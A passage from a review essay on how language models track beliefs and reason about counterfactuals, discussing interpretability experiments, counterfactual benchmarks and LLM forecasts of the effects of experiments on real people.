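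The most revealing swap uses a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the final token from this run into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tried. This is unsurprising, since the model has already retrieved the word by then.

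Making the same swap between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the second story, but we would expect it if the inserted activity represented "first drink", because the first drink is tea in the second story and beer in the original. Reciting a remembered answer would not explain this result.

Two other swaps support the account. In one, the second story had the same two sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the activity at "beer" and at "coffee" with the activity at the same word in the reordered story. Only the labels differed, but the answer switched to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. In the other, they changed the labels on the characters and containers, which switched the answer only if they also held the activity at "beer" and "coffee" fixed. Otherwise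 both copies of each label changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same.

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (405 billion). They chose these models because each got more than 80% of such questions right, and they patched only stories for which the model had answered correctly. The experiments therefore help explain how these models succeed, but provide little evidence about the many models that did badly. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) got only 53% of the questions right even when neither character knew what the other was doing.

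### What Bob can see

If we ask what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee". The researchers ran the model on stories in which one character couldn't see the other, and inserted the model's internal activity from versions in which that character could.

Swapping the model's activations at the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but making both at once did. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, in which the model creates a label for the fact that Bob can see Carla, keeps one copy at that sentence and sends another to the question. In the middle layers, changing only one copy leaves the two mismatched. The researchers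 are less sure what this lookback retrieves. Their best guess is Carla's label, which would let the model look up what she did and add it to what Bob knows.

This is strong evidence that the models follow a general procedure in these stories, but the stories are easy in two ways. The prompt includes the rule that characters know only what they have done or can observe, so the model doesn't have to supply it. The characters are also never mistaken, so Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea. The researchers found similar steps in BigToM, an existing collection that includes mistaken characters, but they could repeat only some of their experiments on it, and the model encoded the labels differently there. When they added a third character, none of the three models consistently kept track of who could see whom.

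*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites warnings that patching shows what contributes to an answer in one set-up, not a model's whole method, and that results can vary considerably with the researchers' choices.

### Photographs, programs and indirect speech

The procedure may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares beliefs with other things that can go out of date. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third version is a few lines of Python. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old value, but if it only gives the list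 a second name, the change appears under both names.

Sahin and colleagues patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A later group retrieved the answer. In the out-of-date test, the pattern of effects across heads was similar for beliefs and photographs (correlation 0.76) and more similar for beliefs and programs (0.90).

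They also measured how activity in the first group differed between outdated and current photographs, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The photograph difference pushed the model towards the other location slightly more strongly than the difference from belief stories did. The difference from Python programs was about 75% as effective. The belief difference transferred less well to programs, where it was only 36% as effective as the programs' own difference.

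Because the component also handles Python, it is harder to conclude that stories taught the model this procedure. The model could have learned it from computer code, or from any text in which a record, such as an old map or a news report that was later corrected, stops matching what it describes. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the component emerges in pretraining or post-training. Post-training may help. In Prakash and colleagues' tests, when one character could see the other, Qwen2.5-14B got 43% of the questions right before post-training and 91% after it, but the earlier version may simply have been worse at following the prompt's instructions. None of these experiments varied the training text, which would be necessary to show that narrative was responsible.

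Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for components that theory of mind shares with understanding indirect speech. For example, when a host tells a guest that it's getting late, the guest has to work out what the host wants. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted indirect-speech scores better than general language ability did.

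The researchers then compared activity inside 20 of the models on items that involve mental states, such as stories about mistaken people, and items that don't, such as stories about outdated photographs and timetables. They set to zero the units whose activity differed most, at most 1% of the total. Scores fell on tests of both theory of mind and indirect speech, but did not clearly fall on tests of general language.

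Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the same number of unresponsive units did. They also could not confirm that removing the selected units harmed indirect speech more than general language. Performance on an object-tracking task fell about as much as on the social tasks. Some of what theory of mind and indirect speech share may therefore be a general ability to keep track of things, which would fit Sahin and colleagues' results.

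### A premise beside the facts

To judge a counterfactual, a model has to keep the supposed version of events separate from the real one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied this with very short texts. In one, a cup might be blue in reality but green if things were different. In others, the second colour is the object's colour in a painting, a dream, someone's belief or the past.

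In three models with about 3 billion parameters, probes could recover both colours at a later mention of the cup. Four or fewer directions in a model's activity were enough to control which colour it gave. When Steele and colleagues found these directions using one kind of text, such as counterfactuals, the same directions largely controlled the answer in the other kinds too, including text about beliefs. So these models seem to use much the same format for what Alice believes and for what would have been the case. The researchers think this selection and the lookbacks are two stages of one mechanism.

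One of the three models, Pythia-2.8b, had no post-training, so predicting text can be enough for a model to learn to keep two versions apart. But Rivière, Jones and Trott found that no Pythia model beat chance on their false-belief passages. Keeping two versions apart is evidently easier than working out which one a character has in mind, and Steele and colleagues' texts state that outright.

They also tested whether a model uses the version it has stored, by adding a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. The directions that controlled the model's conclusion differed from those that controlled the colour it reported. A model might therefore repeat a premise correctly but reason from something else, as happened with Mary and the mouldy chips.

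Real counterfactuals are also harder because the premise usually contradicts something the model learned in training. If we ask what would have happened had Booth missed, the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge of Lincoln's death. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that attention to a statement in the prompt can suppress recall of the stored fact, so the prompt's version prevails. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that small models were easier to push towards copying a false statement than towards recalling the truth. However, there may be no single mechanism that switches a model between the two. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes earlier work in which attention heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could exchange roles when the conflict changed slightly.

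A counterfactual requires more than suppressing a fact. Pearl's first step is to infer the hidden conditions, and Steele and colleagues' texts leave nothing to infer. *Counterfactual reasoning* did study that step, but with artificial data, a very different task from inferring how angry a brother was. A network saw pairs of numbers and had to infer the hidden disturbance behind one pair, then predict the result of a different input with the same disturbance.

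### More characters and deeper beliefs

Labels based on order of appearance work well for two characters, such as Bob and Carla, but less well for many characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) patched nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". With 20 items, order controlled the answer for those at the beginning and end of the list. For items in the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour and often pointed to a neighbouring item.

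The models compensated by looking for the word in the question, such as "Ann", or by using a direct pointer to the answer. A formula that combined all three methods matched one model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Order alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every answer as equally likely. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler, the information about order almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list. These lists don't involve beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues' account depends on the same kind of label, and a novel is much longer than 10,000 tokens.

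Beliefs about other people's beliefs cause a different problem. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories written so that each layer of a question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, depends on a separate event. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, hiding one paragraph at a time from the part of each model's computation that dealt with the question and answer.

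When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determined the answer made that answer far less probable. Their errors often came from answering a shorter version of the question, with fewer layers of belief. On questions with four layers, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter version. In most of these errors, the model relied on the paragraph that determined the shorter version's answer, and hiding the paragraph needed for the full question made almost no difference. Both models scored about 10% on questions with at least two layers where no shorter version had the same answer as the full question.

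Twenty human participants, who couldn't reread the stories, also did badly, getting only 7% of the four-layer questions right, so ordinary judgment probably doesn't depend on tracking four layers. But it can depend on two, as when the woman missed her brother's wedding because of what she thought he wanted. On two-layer questions, the models' most common mistake was to give the second person's own belief. Her brother did want her there, so a model making this mistake would answer that she thought he did.

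## Changing one fact and following the consequences

Alec's daughter wants more blocks to play with, and Alec thinks blocks will develop her scientific mind. He buys some with letters on them. She spells words with them instead of building structures, and Alec is happy to see her verbal ability developing. Now suppose that Alec couldn't afford new blocks. How does the story end?

The story comes from TimeTravel, a collection that Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. Each story has five sentences. One person replaced the second sentence with one that no longer fitted the ending, and another rewrote the last three sentences, changing as little as possible. In the rewritten version, Alec makes lettered blocks himself. His daughter still spells words with them, and he is still happy about it.

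The rewriter had to accept that there was no money for blocks, keep everything this didn't affect (such as the girl's liking for words), and work out the consequences, so any blocks she played with had to come from somewhere other than a shop. This is roughly how a person would follow Pearl's three steps using a causal model in their head. A language model can get any of these steps wrong, for example by having Alec buy the blocks anyway, giving him a daughter who prefers football, or leaving her playing with blocks that nobody bought or made.

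The instruction to change as little as possible makes the task easier to mark, but it also favours endings like the original one. A real father who couldn't afford blocks might well have made none. The new ending fits the premise, but nothing shows that it would have happened. So TimeTravel tests whether a model can revise an ending to fit a changed premise, which is only part of judging how things would have gone.

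In 2019, language models were bad even at revising a story's ending to fit one changed sentence. Qin and colleagues tested 14 versions of OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 and had people rate the new endings on a three-point scale. Human rewrites averaged 2.52 for respecting the changed sentence, and the best model averaged 2.07. Models trained on thousands of human rewrites scored only 1.46 to 1.82, apparently because they had learned to copy the original ending. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer match. When the premise was changed so that he had taken up the guitar, a trained model kept the plot and swapped the nouns, writing that Rob "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song".

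A standard automatic measure, which counts the phrases a rewrite shares with human versions, did not detect this. The trained models scored 77 to 80 points on it, and human rewriters scored 65. Its scores had a correlation of −0.18 with people's ratings of how well the endings fit the changed sentence, so endings that fit worse tended to score slightly higher.

Those scores are out of date, but small models still copy the original endings. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) used TimeTravel again to test models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one story, Kimmy is on her way to Paris when her plane crashes and everyone on board dies. A model trained on human rewrites then described the passengers shopping and visiting historical sites.

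### Word association and stated rules

Most other early tests required a choice or a short answer, which is easier to mark than a story. CRASS (2022) consists of 274 what-if questions with answers checked by people. IfQA (2023) consists of questions that suppose something false, and its scoring compares each reply with a reference answer.

A model can often pass such tests by association. If a question supposes that cats are vegetarians, the word "vegetarians" alone makes "cabbages" a likelier answer than "fish". In the 2023 paper *Counterfactual reasoning*, Jiaxuan Li, Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger tried to separate this effect from real inference. They gave five models this supposition, followed by an unfinished sentence about what families would feed their cats, and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish".

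On a large set of such items, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the premise 71% of the time, and the other models did so 34% to 67% of the time. The researchers then began the second sentence with "In reality", which made fish the right answer even though the word "vegetarians" still appeared. GPT-3's preference for answers like cabbages fell to 28%. No other model's preference fell by more than nine percentage points, which suggests that those models had mostly been responding to words like "vegetarians".

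Even GPT-3 did some of this. In a third experiment, the animals were called only "pets", so knowing about cats was no help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, and "because the pets are vegetarians" states that they are. When asked what people in fact feed the pets, GPT-3 preferred fish to cabbages 48% of the time after "if" and 32% after "because", so the grammar affected its answers. But with no first sentence it preferred fish 74% of the time, so the word "vegetarians" still pushed it strongly towards cabbages even after "if".

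Li and colleagues also found, perhaps surprisingly, that models followed a premise better when they were more confident in the real fact it contradicted. They suggest this is because facts that appear often in the training text probably also appear more often in counterfactuals. If so, the models learned something from "what if" sentences, though perhaps only which words tend to follow them.

Rule-based tests remove the help that familiar words give. CLadder, from 2023, puts formal causal questions into everyday language, much like Bareinboim and colleagues' example of an invented clinic. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses nonsense names in about 1,200 questions, so that a model has to work from the stated rules. Most of the models tested did about as well as random guessing. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World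 Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* that CLadder's questions need probability calculations, so a wrong answer may be a mistake in arithmetic.

Newer models do much better. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of test to six recent models, which scored between 77% and 86% on CounterBench and between 90% and 93% on IfQA. Models can now usually apply a causal rule that someone has written down for them, but human situations such as a family quarrel don't come with written rules.

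### Editing this situation or writing another one

A surgeon sees a clear fracture in a patient's femur and schedules surgery. The staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. What would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead?

In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues expected an answer in which the baffled staff report the matter to the hospital's medical board. The bone would still have been broken in the counterfactual, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote instead that it was intact, that the patient had soft-tissue inflammation, and that the staff processed the referral.

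This is a sensible medical story, but it is about a different patient. Raghavan and colleagues call this associational generation. The model has described what is usually going on when a surgeon recommends physiotherapy, whereas a causal edit would describe what physiotherapy would have led to in this case. Imagining the two brothers' quarrel with a colder man in it is the same mistake. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the case. A hospital might use it to teach staff when to report a colleague, for example, but Claude's version contains nothing to report.

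In another scenario, a professor notices that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on his drive to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear. Training on stories, where such details usually matter to the plot, may encourage this mistake.

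CoBe has 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words, and 30% concern human activities and behaviour. A rewrite fails if it changes something the premise doesn't affect, or doesn't change something the premise does affect. It also fails if it uses the wrong connecting word, such as "because of the storm" where the new version needs "despite the storm". In some scenarios, the rewrite is also checked for whether a quantity moves in the right direction, or whether an unstated background fact stays the same. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, was not far behind at 48.5%. The most common fault was generally changing things that the premise doesn't affect.

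These scores probably understate the models' ability, partly because some of the marking depends on a convention. In one scenario, faulty wiring and uncomfortable seats give an audience a terrible experience, and the model has to say what would have happened "had there been an excellent audience experience". Claude assumed that the wiring worked and the seats were comfortable. The accepted answer leaves both as they were and says that the audience had an excellent time anyway. That is correct under Pearl's rule, which never changes earlier events to explain a premise. But the audience's experience is the last event in the story, so the premise has no consequences to follow, and the question can naturally be read as asking how such an evening could have come about. The surgeon's case is a clearer error, because the recommendation does have consequences and the model missed them.

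Some of the accepted answers are also doubtful. In one passage, someone is going to a morning ceremony at a temple, hears that parking nearby fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. The model has to edit the passage so that there is plenty of parking all morning. GPT-5.4 Pro had the person leave after sunrise. This was marked wrong on the grounds that a morning ceremony means leaving before sunrise whatever the parking is like. Most readers would surely think the parking was the reason for the early start.

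Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the answers, including its own. Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 answers from one model with the majority verdicts of three people. The verdicts matched on 77 answers, and in 21 of the 23 disagreements Claude failed an answer that the people had passed. In total, the people passed 67 answers and Claude passed 48. Raghavan and colleagues mostly side with Claude, because some of the disputed answers needed specialist knowledge and others had grammatical faults that people overlooked. However, the people's instructions included a worked example in which an answer failed for changing earlier events, so their agreement can't show that most English speakers would take the questions to mean that earlier events must stay the same.

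### Where the chain breaks

A failed rewrite doesn't show which part of the reasoning went wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested the parts separately. One of their examples is a student from a poor family who gets no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with tutoring? Their method has four stages:

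1. Pick out the relevant facts, which are tutoring, family income, study time and the score.
2. Draw a graph of which facts affect which. Tutoring affects study time, for instance, and study time affects the score.
3. Identify the fact that the question changes.
4. Work out the new study time, and from that the new score.

They tested seven models on 11 collections of problems, including CRASS. At each stage they gave the model the right answers to the earlier stages, so that one mistake wouldn't cause another. The models were good at drawing the graph and at finding the changed fact. They were weaker at working out the altered outcome, even with the correct graph in front of them. On CRASS, GPT-5 scored 88 out of 100 for outcomes and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, scored 64. (The scale penalises both missing answers and extra ones.)

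So the hard part seems to be carrying the consequences forward. But the high graph scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the graphs all connect the same four kinds of fact in much the same way. Yang and colleagues attribute the scores to models applying that pattern as a rule. Most of the collections are also about things like computer code, pictures and arithmetic.

Models were worse at picking out the relevant facts when the text left one unstated, as stories about people often do. The accepted answers are debatable here too. In one problem, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected link between running and collapsing is dehydration. A model using a more elaborate method of reasoning suggested overexertion or lack of training. Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but the text doesn't mention dehydration either.

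Yamin and colleagues studied a different weakness, which is losing track of what causes what in a story. They had language models write short narratives from known chains of events, then asked models whether one event led to another. In one narrative, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, but the fundraiser comes first in the text. GPT-4o did well when causes appeared before effects and much worse when the order was reversed. It often seemed to treat whichever event came first in the text as the cause.

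GPT-4o also let general knowledge override the story. In one narrative, a stressful job costs a woman sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. Someone who answers from general knowledge will deny that the job made her happier, although in the story it did. On other narratives, built from sentences that people had written, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time when the story agreed with its prior knowledge and 52% when it didn't. Telling it to reason step by step raised the second figure only to 58%.

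This would be a serious weakness in judging particular people, who are often exceptions. Suppose the older brother hates being apologised to, because their father used to apologise and then do the same thing again. A model that relies on how people usually respond to apologies will mispredict his reaction, even if the story explains it. Novels contain many such people, but reading about them doesn't help if the model fails to use what the story says about the next one.

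Accuracy on the conflicting cases rose from 52% to 93% when GPT-4o first listed all the causal links in a story and the researchers then read the answer off that list. In the fully artificial stories, most of this gain disappeared when the model answered using both its list and the story. So GPT-4o could extract the right causes and still not use them, much as other models failed to use what they knew about Mary and the mouldy chips. Yamin and colleagues asked about causes, not counterfactuals. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and current ones may do better.

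*Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that needs no accepted answers. A model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and then answers a third time with the change undone. For example, it might say whether 6 is divisible by 2, then whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were prime, then whether 6 is divisible by 2 once that assumption is dropped. The first and third answers should match. On a set of school mathematics problems, most of the small open models tested were correct more often than they were consistent, which the paper takes as a sign that they had memorised some of the answers.

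This check would be too easy to pass, although not needing accepted answers is an advantage when the subject is people. The account of the two brothers already says that they made up, so if we remove the apology and then restore it, the model can pass by repeating that ending, whatever answer it gave in between. Even on questions with no stated ending, a model can pass by being wrong in the same way both times.

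### Open questions about history and society

WhatIfBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is the closest of these tests to the questions historians argue about. It has 220 open questions, with 113 on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 on a mix of the two. One question is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The model writes an explanation within a generous length limit, and no single outcome counts as correct.

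Since there is no right outcome to compare with, Wang and colleagues mark the explanation. Half of the mark comes from its causal links:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into short claims.
2. It labels how the claims are related, for example as cause, contrast or background. This turns the answer into a graph, with claims as points and relations as arrows.
3. The program keeps only the causal arrows.
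4. For each of these, GPT-5.4 says yes or no to whether the answer explicitly states that link. The score is the percentage of yeses.

For instance, one answer about the pilots includes the claim that women's deaths in combat would have forced Americans to confront questions about women's equality decades earlier. This claim gives one causal arrow, from the deaths to the questions.

The other half of the score comes from criteria written for each question, such as whether the answer explains the main mechanisms, covers later consequences and states what is uncertain. GPT-5.4 gives a mark from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The pilots answer averaged 5. The final score is the average of the two halves.

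| Model | Links, science | Links, history and society | Criteria, science | Criteria, history and society | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
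| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

Every model's link score was lower on history and society than on science, by between 8 and 16 points. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 with two prompts designed for counterfactual questions. With one, its link score on history and society rose from 57 to 68 while its score on science fell from 73 to 64. With the other, the two scores were almost equal, at 70 and 69. A prompt can't add to a model's knowledge of history, so at least for GPT-5.5 much of the original gap must come from how it wrote its answers, even if models also understand physics better than they understand people. People who write about history often leave readers to infer the connection between two events, and a model trained on their work may do the same.

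Wang and colleagues also sorted the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common fault for every model, appearing in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Premise drift occurs when an answer departs from the altered premise, often by returning to real-world facts. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones might later describe people sharing videos from their phones. This fault appeared in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the others'.

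Premise drift is the more worrying fault, because an answer that reverts to the real facts no longer addresses the question. The figures for missing links are harder to interpret because the researchers assigned that label partly from the link scores.

### What the marks measure

The link score measures whether an answer states its causal links. Wang and colleagues say it does not judge whether those links are true. The judge must say no to a link that only outside knowledge supports, even if the link is obvious to an informed reader. A false link gets a yes if the answer states it clearly. Sunstein's parody about a Gore presidency could therefore score very well if it spelled out how each step led to the next.

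It may also be too strict about what counts as stating a link. People who checked a sample of the graphs accepted at least 93% of the causal relations in them, but the judge accepted on average only 54% to 66% of the links in each model's answers. The two checks evidently used different standards, and an ordinary reader would probably find some of the "missing" links in the text.

The criteria do require some knowledge of the world, because the judge has to lower the mark for serious factual errors. There is also no settled standard for whether an answer should change earlier history. The pilots answer got its lowest mark, 3 out of 10, for failing to describe an earlier change in American society that would have made female combat pilots possible. CoBe would fail an answer for adding that kind of change, so a model that learned either rule thoroughly would do badly on the other test. If we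 want to know what the pilots would have achieved in 1943, we should change as little earlier history as possible, or we will end up describing a different country. But we need the earlier change if we are asking whether the policy could ever have come about.

Another problem is that the questions come from public websites, including Quora, the AlternateHistory forum and the *xkcd* "What If" series. Wang and colleagues reworded them, but the original discussions are probably in the models' training data. Where Wang and colleagues had these discussions, they also used them to identify the mechanisms that a good answer should cover, so a model could score well on the criteria by recalling what people said there. The questions are also not much like the case of the brothers. In the history and society group, the largest category is about states, regimes and long-run history, and the next largest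 is about war and geopolitics.

WhatIfBench's final scores rank the six models in almost the same order as a general index of AI ability (correlation 0.94). With only six models, this could be partly luck, but it suggests that WhatIfBench mainly measures general ability, including the ability to write a full and orderly explanation. IfQA and CounterBench rank the same models quite differently. For example, Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and fifth on WhatIfBench.

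A model can judge these answers fairly consistently. Wang and colleagues' final scores correlated at 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between one person and another. The six models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. Answers that just restated the question scored 6 out of 100, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers made little difference to its scores. These results are good evidence that the model judges apply the marking rules much as people do, but not that high-scoring answers are true, because the people used the same kind of rules and had no better way of knowing what would have happened.

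People agree much less about stories. Liu and colleagues had three people rate 200 rewritten TimeTravel stories without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, realizes he has forgotten his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One reader called this impossible, since someone with no money can afford nothing. Another thought Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but still had his usual cash. Both readings are reasonable. One reader's ratings of whether a story was logical had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the middle rating of the other two.

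Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as the people by this standard. Across four qualities, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the readers' median rating, compared with 0.40 for a typical reader. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because it was measured against the median of three readers' ratings, while each reader was measured against the median of the other two, which is less stable. A model that predicts readers' reactions this well could be useful to a novelist. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know whether Evan would have bought a helmet or gone home, because the readers don't know what he would have done.

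A test could do more to check whether an explanation is true, even without a right answer. WhatIfBench's criteria give credit for comparing the imagined American pilots with the women who flew in combat for the Soviet Union, whether or not the comparison supports the answer. According to the answer about the pilots, a combat record would have made it harder to push women out of the armed forces after 1945. A historian can compare that prediction with what happened to the Soviet women after the war, which would apply the last of Tetlock and Belkin's tests, on checkable implications. The comparison wouldn't settle what would have happened in the United States, but if combat service did little for women's position in the Soviet forces, the answer would need to explain why America would have been different.

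## Predicting what an intervention does to real people

A historian can check a claim about the imagined American pilots only indirectly, by looking at women who flew for another country. Psychologists and economists can often test a claim more directly, by changing something and measuring what follows. In a Swedish trial, researchers offered some people 200 kronor to have a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and offered others nothing. They assigned the offer at random, so the two groups were alike on average beforehand, and the difference between their vaccination rates measures the effect of the offer. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026), which later used this trial to test language models, gives the published effect as 4.2 percentage points.

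Results like this are the best check on a model's predictions, because a model that forecasts many of them well must have learned something true about how people respond.

### Getting a forecast and scoring it

Researchers get forecasts from language models in two main ways. One is to simulate the participants. Researchers describe a person to the model, show it what people in one group saw, and ask how this person would respond. They do this for many people in each group, then subtract one group's average answer from the other's to get the predicted effect. The other way is to give the model the plan of the study and ask for the effect directly.

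The right way to score a forecast depends on its use. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, and anyone who relied on the model would choose the best message, but every forecast is twice the real effect. Researchers therefore also measure the size of the errors. They often express errors in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person, to compare studies of different outcomes, such as test scores and income. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, 0.1 SD is 5 percentage points. Mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so one error of 0.3 SD counts as much as nine errors of 0.1 SD.

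A model can also score well by reproducing the published result from its training data. When Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the Swedish trial, it forecast that the payment would have an effect of 4.2 points, the same as the published figure. The effect was 4.7 points in the data they had set aside for scoring. GPT-4o's training data may well include the paper, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that data. However, OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the trial's results even though the trial is in its training data.

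Testing models on results published after their training cutoff makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out, because researchers often present their findings at seminars or on their websites long before publishing them.

### Seventy survey experiments

In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples totaling 119,330 Americans. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. Ashokkumar's group described American respondents to GPT-4, gave it the messages and questions the real participants had seen, and compared its simulated answers across conditions.

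GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the 469 effects the experiments measured, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts are a higher standard than a typical person's because averaging cancels out some individual mistakes. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the results can't explain it.

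They also tested the model on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. So the drop reflects the difficulty of predicting megastudies as much as the model's limitations.

GPT-4's main fault was overestimating the size of effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley says its forecasts were about twice as large as the real effects. This matters little to a health service that only wants to know which of several reminder letters works best, but a great deal to one deciding whether any letter is worth the postage. Halving every forecast would help, but twofold is an average, and the error in a particular study may be much larger or smaller.

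GPT-4's forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and people made partly different mistakes. Bickley also reports that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences favouring white and Republican samples.

Bickley warns that a system may predict people's responses by matching patterns, without understanding why people respond as they do. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of its forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust the forecast itself. A pattern that correctly predicts the effect of a message nobody has tested is useful knowledge about people, even if the model can't explain it.

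A more serious limit is the kind of experiment. Most survey experiments ask people to read something and answer questions about it, a task that a language model can imitate most directly. An experiment that pays people to have an injection is much less like that task.

The ability also seems to have appeared fairly suddenly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts of the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the forecasts of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's immediate predecessor. These figures come from a single study, and another might rank GPT-4 and the experts differently, but the gap between the two models is too large to dismiss easily.

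### Forecasts from study plans

Economists' experiments often change something in people's lives instead of showing them a message. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models on studies whose results first appeared in 2026. The studies' interventions included online "buddies" for job seekers, an AI tutor in schools, and conversations with an AI meant to reduce loneliness.

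Vivalt started from plans that researchers had filed in public registries. One model wrote forecasting questions from each plan, and another checked them. Neither model saw the results. This produced 14,103 questions. Vivalt excluded most of them because the eventual paper didn't report a number that clearly answered them, and others because the effect couldn't be converted to standard deviations or the match was too poor. That left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

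The models then forecast each effect from the plan alone, without web access, giving an average forecast and a range. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that appeared after that model's cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, was scored on 862 questions from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be under 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time.

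Most of the real effects were small, so even a forecaster who knew nothing about the interventions would have made small errors. The table therefore includes two simple rules: guessing zero every time, and guessing the average effect in the other papers. All figures are mean squared errors for the papers from May onwards.

| Forecast | All 862 questions | 538 questions, sampling noise subtracted |
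|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

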